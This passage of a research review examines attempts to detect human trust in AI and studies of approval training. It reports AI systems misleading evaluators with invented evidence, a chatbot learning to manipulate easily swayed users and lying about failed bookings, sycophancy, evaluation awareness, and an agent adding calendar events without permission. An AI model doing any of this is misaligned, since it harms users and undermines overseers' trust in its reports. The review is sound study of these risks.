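Ayoub and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as trust and anything lower as distrust. Their best model had an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines the share of trusting moments that a detector finds with the share of its "trust" labels that are correct. Because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings counted as trust, a program with no sensors that labelled every moment "trust" would have scored almost as well. The table includes that program and shows how many low-trust moments each version found, calculated from the published results.

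| | Accuracy | F1 score | Low-trust moments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "trust" | 78% | 88% | 0% |
| Model trained on all ratings | 82% | 89% | 31% |
| Model trained on equal numbers of each | 75% | 76% | 70% |

The model with the best headline score missed more than two thirds of the moments when trust was low. The version trained on equal numbers of low-trust and trusting moments was much better at finding them, but it also mistook 20% of trusting moments for low trust. If low trust were as rare as in the full data, this version would flag about 151 of every 1,000 moments correctly and about 157 wrongly. About half the time, a car that offered reassurance at every flag would be reassuring a driver who already trusted it.

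The researchers tested the models by splitting the ratings into ten parts. Unless each driver's ratings all stayed in the same part, we can't tell from the results how the models would do with a new driver.

Four of the seven measurements in the best version concerned where the drivers looked. For example, frequent glances at the centre screen, which showed the road ahead, pointed to lower trust. These measurements are closer to behaviour than to a bodily state, because a driver who keeps looking up from the game is checking on the car. They are also the most practical part of the method, because a camera can follow a driver's eyes, whereas few people would wear an EEG headset to use a chatbot, even where the law allows emotion recognition.

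### Inferring trust from what people do

Robots usually have to infer trust from behaviour alone. *OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) models a person's trust in a robot they supervise. It treats trust as a hidden state and continually updates its estimate from the robot's performance, the person's interventions and any explicit feedback. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot also inferred trust from interventions, but used the estimate to plan its next action.

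A simplified version with invented numbers and only two levels of trust shows how such an update works. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance that the supervisor trusts the robot. The robot then makes a mistake. If a mistake turns 30% of trusting supervisors into doubters, the chance falls to 35%. Next the model takes account of what the supervisor does. If doubters take over 60% of the time after a mistake, and trusting supervisors 10% of the time, a takeover lowers the chance of trust to 8%:

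$$\frac{0.35\times 0.1}{0.35\times 0.1+0.65\times 0.6}\approx 0.08$$

If the supervisor leaves the robot alone, the chance rises to 55%. Explicit feedback works the same way. If the supervisor says she trusts the robot, the model weighs her answer by how often trusting and doubtful people would give it. The model then uses the new estimate as the starting point for the next step.

The estimate depends on those percentages being right for the person in question. A bored supervisor might take over 60% of the time whatever she thinks of the robot. Her takeover would not be evidence of how much she trusts it, so the estimate should stay at 35%, but the model would still cut it to 8%.

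A takeover also doesn't show whether the supervisor doubts the machine's ability or its intentions. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. People's overall trust was strongly correlated with how capable they thought the drone was, and also with what they thought of its intentions.

*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) also objects that models of this type, called dynamic Bayesian networks, don't describe mathematically how trust settles as a person keeps working with the same robot. It recommends the Beta distribution instead, as in Guo and Yang's model, where each new experience matters less as experience accumulates.

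### Two weeks with the same assistant

Most experiments on trust last about an hour, which is too short to show trust settling. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 volunteers through five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, they looked for soldiers in 30 images, making a first decision, seeing an AI recommendation and then making a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start of the session and after every ten images, and received feedback the next day. Depending on the group, the feedback was a ranking alone, a ranking with scores for the person and the AI, or a ranking with six worked examples.

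The researchers designed their model for settings such as the military, where people may learn how well an AI system performed only much later, or never. They therefore objected to earlier models that always use the system's performance as an input. Their own model's inputs included the type and content of the feedback people got, how often the AI disagreed with a person's first decision, and how often the final decision matched the AI's recommendation.

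The first version of the model had an R² of 64.9% on ratings held out of training. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. Always guessing the overall average scores 0%, and perfect prediction scores 100%. Adding running totals of past events and dropping two inputs that didn't help raised R² to 70.4%. The typical error was then 0.65 points on the seven-point scale.

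However, the inputs also included each participant's identification number and first trust rating. A 12-input version had an R² of 69.9%, which fell to 60.7% without the identification number and to 52.0% without the first rating. Removing any other single input lowered R² by little more than two percentage points. The identification number can help only if the model has trained on other ratings from the same person, so the main result doesn't apply to people whose ratings it hasn't trained on.

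A model can also have a high R² without following changes in trust. Suppose half of a group usually rates its trust around 3 and the other half around 6, and each person's ratings typically vary by half a point. A model that always predicts each person's usual rating would have an R² of 90% while missing every rise and fall. Fer and colleagues' model did use recent events, which helped a little, but most of its accuracy seems to come from identifying who tends to be trusting, whereas a trust-adaptive system has to detect when trust goes wrong.

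Guo and Yang's model of trust in drones also relied on ratings from the person whose trust it predicted. Both studies suggest that asking people from time to time how far they trust the system is a simple way to improve an estimate. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did this after every problem. But drivers can't keep stopping to fill in a rating, and chatbot users may not bother.

### Accepting, checking and challenging

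A chatbot mostly has to judge trust from text. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people react to chatbots' answers outside the laboratory, using 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. About three quarters of these messages responded to something the user could have checked. A language model labelled each of those as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "What is your source?") or challenging it, for instance by offering a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer 29% of the time.

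Biswas and Lin then tried to predict the user's reaction before it came. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a message in a given category higher than one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model using features of the chatbot's answer, such as hedges, links and appeals to authority, reached 0.551. One using the conversation's topic, purpose and how far it had gone reached 0.592. Both results are only slightly better than chance. The tests never split a conversation between training and test data, so they show performance on new cases more fairly than most of the studies above. A model that also used the user's earlier reactions and choice of words might do better.

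Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge an answer if they had done so at the previous opportunity. But when Biswas and Lin compared messages within the same conversation, the difference shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method. Some conversations contain much more questioning throughout than others, often because of the task. People who wanted technical help questioned the chatbot far more than people who wanted help with writing. Someone fixing a program has to report each error, so a chatbot that treated every challenge as a loss of trust would often be reacting to the task instead.

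The labels are fairly sound. One person reviewed 200 messages labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. But Biswas and Lin note that the labels record what users visibly do, not how much they trust the AI. A user who moves on without comment may have looked the answer up in another window. One who asks "Are you sure?" may be about to follow the advice and want a last confirmation.

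### Asking a language model how the user feels

A developer could also give a language model the transcript and ask it to rate the user's state. Whether or not the rating is right, the model should at least give the same one when asked again. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska tested this in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, a preprint from May 2026. They had three models that accept audio (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rate 552 segments from 15 contact-centre calls, four times each. The ratings covered 213 measures, including emotion, engagement and style of thinking.

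They judged repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Let $B$ measure how much the ratings vary between segments, $W$ how much they vary between repeated runs on the same segment, and $k$ the number of runs:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{B-W}{B+(k-1)W}$$

With four runs, a measure whose $B$ is five times its $W$ has an ICC of 0.5, which Krzemińska and colleagues call moderate. An ICC of 0.9, which they call excellent, requires $B$ to be 37 times $W$.

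Only 31 of the 213 measures reached an ICC of 0.9 with all three models. Measures based on counting or length were the steadiest, while measures of emotion were much less steady, with an average ICC between 0.45 and 0.78 depending on the model. Averaging the four runs brought 89 measures up to the excellent standard, but it takes four times as much computing, which is awkward in a live conversation. Averaging also can't remove disagreement between models. Only nine of the 31 steadiest measures had nearly the same values with all three models.

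Newer models may be more repeatable, but not always. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126 measures with excellent repeatability, compared with 46 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet its ratings of emotion were slightly less repeatable on average. Repeatability is only a minimum requirement, because a model can give the same wrong rating every time. The study had no independent record of what the callers felt, so it could not test whether the ratings were accurate.

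### Trust in a text and trust in its reader

Researchers can also study trust using a language model's internal activity, known as its activations. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used 1,400 first-person accounts of things people had bought or paid for, which other people had rated for trustworthiness. They fed the accounts to three small models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) and recorded the activations. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether readers had found an account trustworthy.

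The best probes were right 66.5% of the time for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models pick up signals of trustworthiness during their original training, without anyone teaching them to. Further training on the trust ratings made the signal clearer but left it in much the same place within each model.

The signal is weak, and the accuracy of the best probe overstates it. Yeo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the hundreds of components called attention heads in every model, and tested the probes on a fifth of the accounts, about 280. If the two labels were equally common and the probes were independent and useless, the best of a thousand would be right about 60% of the time by luck. The signal also appeared in other parts of the models and across many layers, so it is unlikely to be luck alone.

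Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show whether a user trusts a chatbot. Yeo and colleagues' probes predict how far readers trust the writer of a text, whereas a chatbot has to estimate how far the writer of a message trusts the chatbot, and the signs are different. An account of a broken kettle may seem trustworthy because it is fair and sounds certain, but a user's message can be just as fair and certain while rejecting everything the chatbot has told him. The ratings also describe how an account struck its readers, not how far one particular user, who may have been let down the day before, trusts the chatbot.

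The finding bears more directly on the alignment worry. If a model's activations contain information about which texts people find trustworthy, training on approval can draw on it to make the model's own answers look trustworthy. (A probe shows only that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it when writing.)

### Simulated users

The most direct test would have real people use an assistant and rate their trust while a language model predicts their ratings. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a study of AI agents that start work without being asked. They tested the agents on simulated users, each with preferences about what an agent may do without permission. Two language models then read the record of each interaction and rated the user's trust from 1 to 5.

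Across runs, these trust ratings correlated strongly with how well the agent did its tasks ($r = 0.70$). They seemed to depend much less on whether the agent had respected the user's wishes. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 acted as independently as the user wanted only 52% of the time, yet the judges gave them 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence.

Oh and colleagues also showed written scenarios to 30 people. In one, a user tells an agent to always ask before adding anything to her calendar. The agent asks once, but two days later it adds a study session without asking. The session fits her calendar and nothing goes wrong. People's trust ratings fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting a user's wishes to overstepping them in this way, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

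The comparison is suggestive, but the people and the language models rated different material. A direct test would give both the same records. The people were also reading about somebody else's calendar, so they had nothing at stake. Still, the result shows the danger of substituting simulated users for real ones. A rating of a simulated user's trust reflects what the judging model associates with trust, and these judges apparently associated it with good work. A developer who relied on them could conclude that overstepping does little to reduce trust in an agent.

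### When the measures disagree

The studies above used the reliability of a sensor, people's ratings and their visible reactions as the true value of trust. These measures can give different results for the same person at the same moment. For example, a driver in Ayoub and colleagues' simulator might rate her trust at 8 but keep glancing at the road because the researchers told her to stay alert. A detector based on her rating would find high trust, while one based on her eyes might find low trust. Her heart rate would be weak evidence of either, because the Tetris game is raising it.

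Bodily signals are the hardest to interpret because they respond to many things besides trust. Both sensor studies cite an experiment in which trust and mental effort each affected skin conductance while people chatted by text. A person can also be calm either because she trusts a system or because she has decided to ignore it. Reliance is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the stakes, as the table-clearing robot study showed with its bottles and wine glass.

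If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, a person's own report is the most direct of these measures, though still imperfect. In Heron and Lau's pilot study, the people who worked with the responsive robot averaged ten points more on one trust questionnaire than on the other. People may also give an answer they think is polite. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people changed how they communicated once they expected a system to analyse them. Srinivasan and Thomason sensibly advise telling users about trust modelling, but doing so may alter the behaviour from which a system infers their trust.

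Researchers could learn more by collecting all three kinds of measure from the same people and testing the detector on people whose data was not used to train it. To separate trust from strain, they could also vary how well the system performs while keeping the task equally difficult. Passing these tests would be much stronger evidence that a detector measures trust than exists for any of those described here.

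For some purposes, a designer may not need to measure trust. To prevent a crash, a car's designer needs a way to detect whether the driver is watching the road, and an eye tracker can check that directly. An AI medical assistant could record whether the doctor opened the guideline before accepting a diagnosis. These measures don't depend on a theory of what the person feels, and they are easier to verify than a trust score. For example, a researcher can watch a recording and see whether the driver looked up.

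## What training on human approval has done to AI systems

Training on approval can teach a system what wins people over even if nobody estimates how much those people trust it, so the poor accuracy of trust detectors is little reassurance. It matters more whether approval and correctness have diverged in systems that developers have trained. Researchers have looked for this divergence in experiments, and companies have encountered it in their products.

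The effects of training on approval depend heavily on who gives it. Developers pay annotators to compare answers, and the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. Users give feedback for free on replies in their own conversations, but by then the model may have a lot of information about them.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

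For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models: a specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' answers. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem.

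People then judged the answers and programs without knowing whether each one came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

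| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first column, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. That column also shows why approval alone can hide the damage. If correctness stayed the same, the figures imply that approved wrong answers rose by about 11% of all answers, while approved right answers fell by about 5%. Approval therefore rose by only about 6% of all answers, while evaluators' mistakes rose by about 16%.

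The models already made up evidence before training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%.

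Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they were not getting lazier. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on these models.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, so its arguments often left evaluators unsure. A developer who compared the systems by approval alone would probably have picked a misleading one.

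### A passage the model had barely seen

These results were influential, but a later re-examination of the code weakens them a good deal. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they had planned to build on the experiment until they noticed that their copy of the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

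The cause was probably how the code handled the passages. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the model received only the first few hundred during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full passages with the shortened ones, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to tell whether its answers were correct.

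Wen and colleagues told their critics that realistic evaluations involve limited information, and that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction. The omission matters because readers would assume the result describes ordinary RLHF, where a developer who noticed that a reward model couldn't see the evidence would normally fix the problem.

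Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. This is good evidence for training on approval, because a reward model trained on people's preferences still pushed the system towards the right answers.

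To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers shortened the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They still report that "reward hacking", or raising the reward without doing the task better, had disappeared, because they count it only when accuracy falls as the reward rises. The original claim doesn't require accuracy to fall. If a model's reward keeps rising while its accuracy stays at chance, it is learning something other than the right answers.

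The re-examination also has gaps, since it reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. It found that in the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens. That limit might explain why the trained model wrote dense code that people found hard to follow, but nobody has rerun the experiment without the limit.

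The original human results still need explaining, since those evaluators did have the passage and accepted more wrong answers anyway. Together, the two studies suggest that approval training teaches persuasion when neither the system nor its judge can work out the right answer, and that arguments a reward model scores highly can also persuade people. They give little evidence of how often this happens in well-run training.

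Carroll, one of the critics, accepts that the danger exists in general. He and his colleagues think the risk is greater when systems are trained on feedback from users, and he co-led the best-known experiment on that kind of training.

### Learning which users to sway

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to give the replies rated thumbs-up and less likely to give those rated thumbs-down.

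The researchers tried four settings. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as going back to drugs. In booking conversations, users couldn't see that the chatbot's booking tool had failed. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked questions that revealed their political views.

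Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through. The lie fits Lang and colleagues' theory, since the person giving the rating couldn't see that the booking had failed.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would thank a therapist for a hard truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, and in one version only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. Each user's short background description implied either that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, for the 2%, or that they made up their own minds, for the rest. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful plans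 of the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Some invented figures show why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are easily swayed. Encouragement wins approval from 90% of them and 5% of other users, while honest advice wins approval from 20% of them and 80% of other users. Honest advice for everyone then earns 78.8% approval, and encouragement for everyone earns 6.7%. Encouraging only the easily swayed and giving everyone else honest advice earns 80.2%. Feedback from the 98% of users with good judgement protects only those users. The developer sees approval rise by 1.4 points and has no obvious reason to worry.

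In effect, the chatbot learned to recognise whose judgement it could sway, although nobody asked it to identify these users and no part of it produced a score. The background descriptions and the feedback both differed between the groups, and training linked the two. Recognising such people is close to detecting overtrust, since a person who depends on a chatbot and readily believes it is likely to trust it too much. The chatbot may not need signs of gullibility, because Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions didn't mention any. It could use any feature that predicts which users will reward bad advice.

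Real users don't arrive with a character description, so the weakness of trust detection offers some protection. With the invented figures above, suppose the chatbot identifies 80% of the easily swayed users but also mistakes 5% of the others for them. Most of the people it encourages would then object, and targeting would lower its approval. Targeting would raise its approval only if it made that mistake with fewer than about 1.5% of the others. Biswas and Lin's models, which did little better than chance at predicting how users would react, were far less accurate than that. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations with the same person has much more information to use.

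#### Safety training and model judges

Williams and colleagues tested two ways of preventing the problem, and neither worked reliably. The first was to mix safety-training examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly. The chatbot did better on standard safety tests, though, so a developer could easily have concluded that the safety training had worked.

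The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this judge, and filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the judge's vetoes could stop the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge could recognise most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases the judge had let through.

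Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after a chatbot was trained on user feedback. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, its scores matched those from before training. The chatbot had learned to exploit those users, and the tests presumably missed this because they included nobody like them.

A model could also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This is easy to confuse with reading trust, since either ability can make a harmful system look safe. An evaluation-aware model notices signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an exam-like question, and may then behave well towards everyone in it, whereas a model that reads trust responds to cues about the person and treats people differently whether or not anyone is testing it. A tester could tell the two apart by adding users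 who seem gullible to an obvious test. The therapy chatbot would probably then misbehave, but a model that was hiding its behaviour from testers probably would not. More varied test users would help to expose a model that reads trust, but exposing an evaluation-aware model requires tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. It quite often wrote openly about manipulating or deceiving users, supposedly for their own benefit. In rare cases, it gave a harmful motive without mentioning the user's good. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so these passages may not show intent, even though they appear to. Training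 had rewarded the advice and not the reasoning, so the chatbot may have been justifying advice that training had already made likely.

No real person took part in the experiment. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the settings was unrealistic, and the figure of 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are easily swayed. Harmful behaviour also emerged in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old. A more capable model might recognise easily swayed users better, but it might also retain more of its safety training, and an experiment from 2024 can't show which effect would be stronger.

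### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder case affected real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

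The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations did too.

OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. It is the company's account of its own mistake, and it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It does show that a reward for approval can be safe or harmful depending on what else the developer rewards, because a stronger main reward signal might have limited the effect of the same ratings.

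Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The company gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. If developers use approval both to train a system and to check it, bad behaviour that won approval in training is likely to win it again in the check.

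OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but measuring it later gives people time to find out that a reply was bad advice.

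### Hearts, thumbs and farewells

Other developers have reported more precise results from live products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would give a message a "love" reaction, then used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, trained with no, moderate or heavy weight on these predictions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

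Moderate weight on the reward raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, and heavy weight raised it by 28%. The version with the heaviest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The researchers concluded that the reward had mainly changed the chatbot's personality, so the rise in approval is not evidence that its answers improved.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on developing chatbots for a live product, offers a likely explanation for why a reward for love reactions would teach a chatbot to say goodbye. The developers found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, around when people thank each other and say good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up can therefore learn to reward the farewell instead of the help that came before it.

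The same developers found three more biases in these ratings:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, drew very different proportions of positive ratings, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
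- The predictions relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

A reward model that gives high scores whenever the user already seems happy is close to recognising trust, because it has learned something about the user's attitude. But its score is no longer a good measure of whether the reply deserved it.

User approval had some value. In a small study, predictions of it broadly agreed with the developers' main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But that model had itself learned from people's preferences, so the agreement doesn't show that either measure tracks the truth. The developers tried using the predictions as a direct reward, without success, and then used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Ranking still favours what users like, but it can choose only among replies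 that the chatbot already produces, whereas direct training keeps pushing the chatbot towards whatever scores highest.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

None of this shows how much of a finished chatbot's sycophancy comes from approval training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational. Researchers had found that some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after RLHF, but they often couldn't tell whether the reward model, the training method or the combination was responsible. The paper describes how people's comparisons could produce a biased reward model, which could then make a system agree more often.

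A standard result about RLHF shows how large the final step can be. Suppose that every reply agreeing with a user's false belief scores $\Delta r$ points higher than every reply correcting it, and that training finds the best policy under the usual penalty for straying from the original model. Then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after}=\text{odds of agreeing before}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

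If raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time, it scores about half a point higher. A model that originally agreed with 30% of false beliefs would then agree with 76% of them after training with $\beta=0.25$, or 98% with $\beta=0.1$. Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a system that agrees almost every time. Likewise, if raters slightly prefer to be corrected, the same training makes correction far more common.

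The paper proposes changing training so that agreement can't rise above its original level, while the model otherwise stays as close as possible to what RLHF would have produced. In the example, agreement would stay at 30%. This would stop RLHF from adding sycophancy, but it wouldn't remove any the model had already picked up from human writing.

### Trust in a system that takes your side

The withdrawn ChatGPT update was sycophantic enough for people to notice within days. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models that stayed in use. It counted how often they explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do when asked for personal advice.

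The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate averaged 48 points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

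These rates leave out replies that were neutral or only implied approval. On ordinary requests for advice, fewer than a third of a typical model's replies were included. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern, but the exact size of the gap depends on the method.

The study also tested models that are no longer new. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), the tests ran between March and August 2025 and covered models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have released several generations since then, so the 49% figure doesn't measure the chatbots that people use in late 2026. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Returning to an earlier version undid the worst of the problem, but earlier versions also showed some sycophancy.

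Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

People who received support became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

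They also trusted the supportive system more. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, trust in its competence was 6 to 8% higher and trust in its morals 6 to 9% higher. The questions about morals covered truthfulness and integrity as well as goodwill. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the system gained a reputation for integrity through behaviour that lacked it. Participants also rated its replies more highly and were 13% more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on any of these reactions would reward sycophancy.

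An important weakness of the live-chat comparison is that it had no neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. They left out a neutral one partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. The difference in trust could therefore come partly from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemned them. Some of that dislike may have been reasonable, since nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts and a chatbot that always blames the user will sometimes be wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because outsiders had already judged them, but the difference in trust there was modest, and each participant saw only one reply.

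One of the experiments also varied whether participants believed their reply came from a person or an AI system, although an AI system had written all the replies. Those who believed it came from AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but they were just as likely to conclude that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise. A detector that correctly measured their lower trust would not have shown how much the reply had influenced them.

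## Whether human trust corrects itself when a system is unreliable

Supporters of a trust-maximising AGI expect it to stay honest because people would catch its lies and stop trusting it. This requires people to notice when the system fails them and then rely on it less. Recent experiments suggest that either step can fail, and that much depends on whether someone tells people the right answer.

### An assistant that was always wrong

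Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The instructions warned participants that the assistant might not always be correct.

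Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

Participants learned the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment and never in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for the truth about half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer.

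| Fifth question | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Participant unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not clearly reduce people's reliance on the assistant (chance could easily explain the difference between 48% and 38%). With feedback, people relied on the unreliable assistant much less, but 61% of those who were unsure still took its advice, compared with the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues estimate would have switched by chance. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because people can choose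 the opposite of what it recommends. The assistant's disagreement should therefore have made people surer of their own answers.

The fourth row suggests that feedback is not enough to correct people's trust. After four of the assistant's answers were confirmed as right, two thirds of people let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% of people who had no feedback. Their trust was reasonable because the assistant had been right until then, but it left them more exposed to the first lie.

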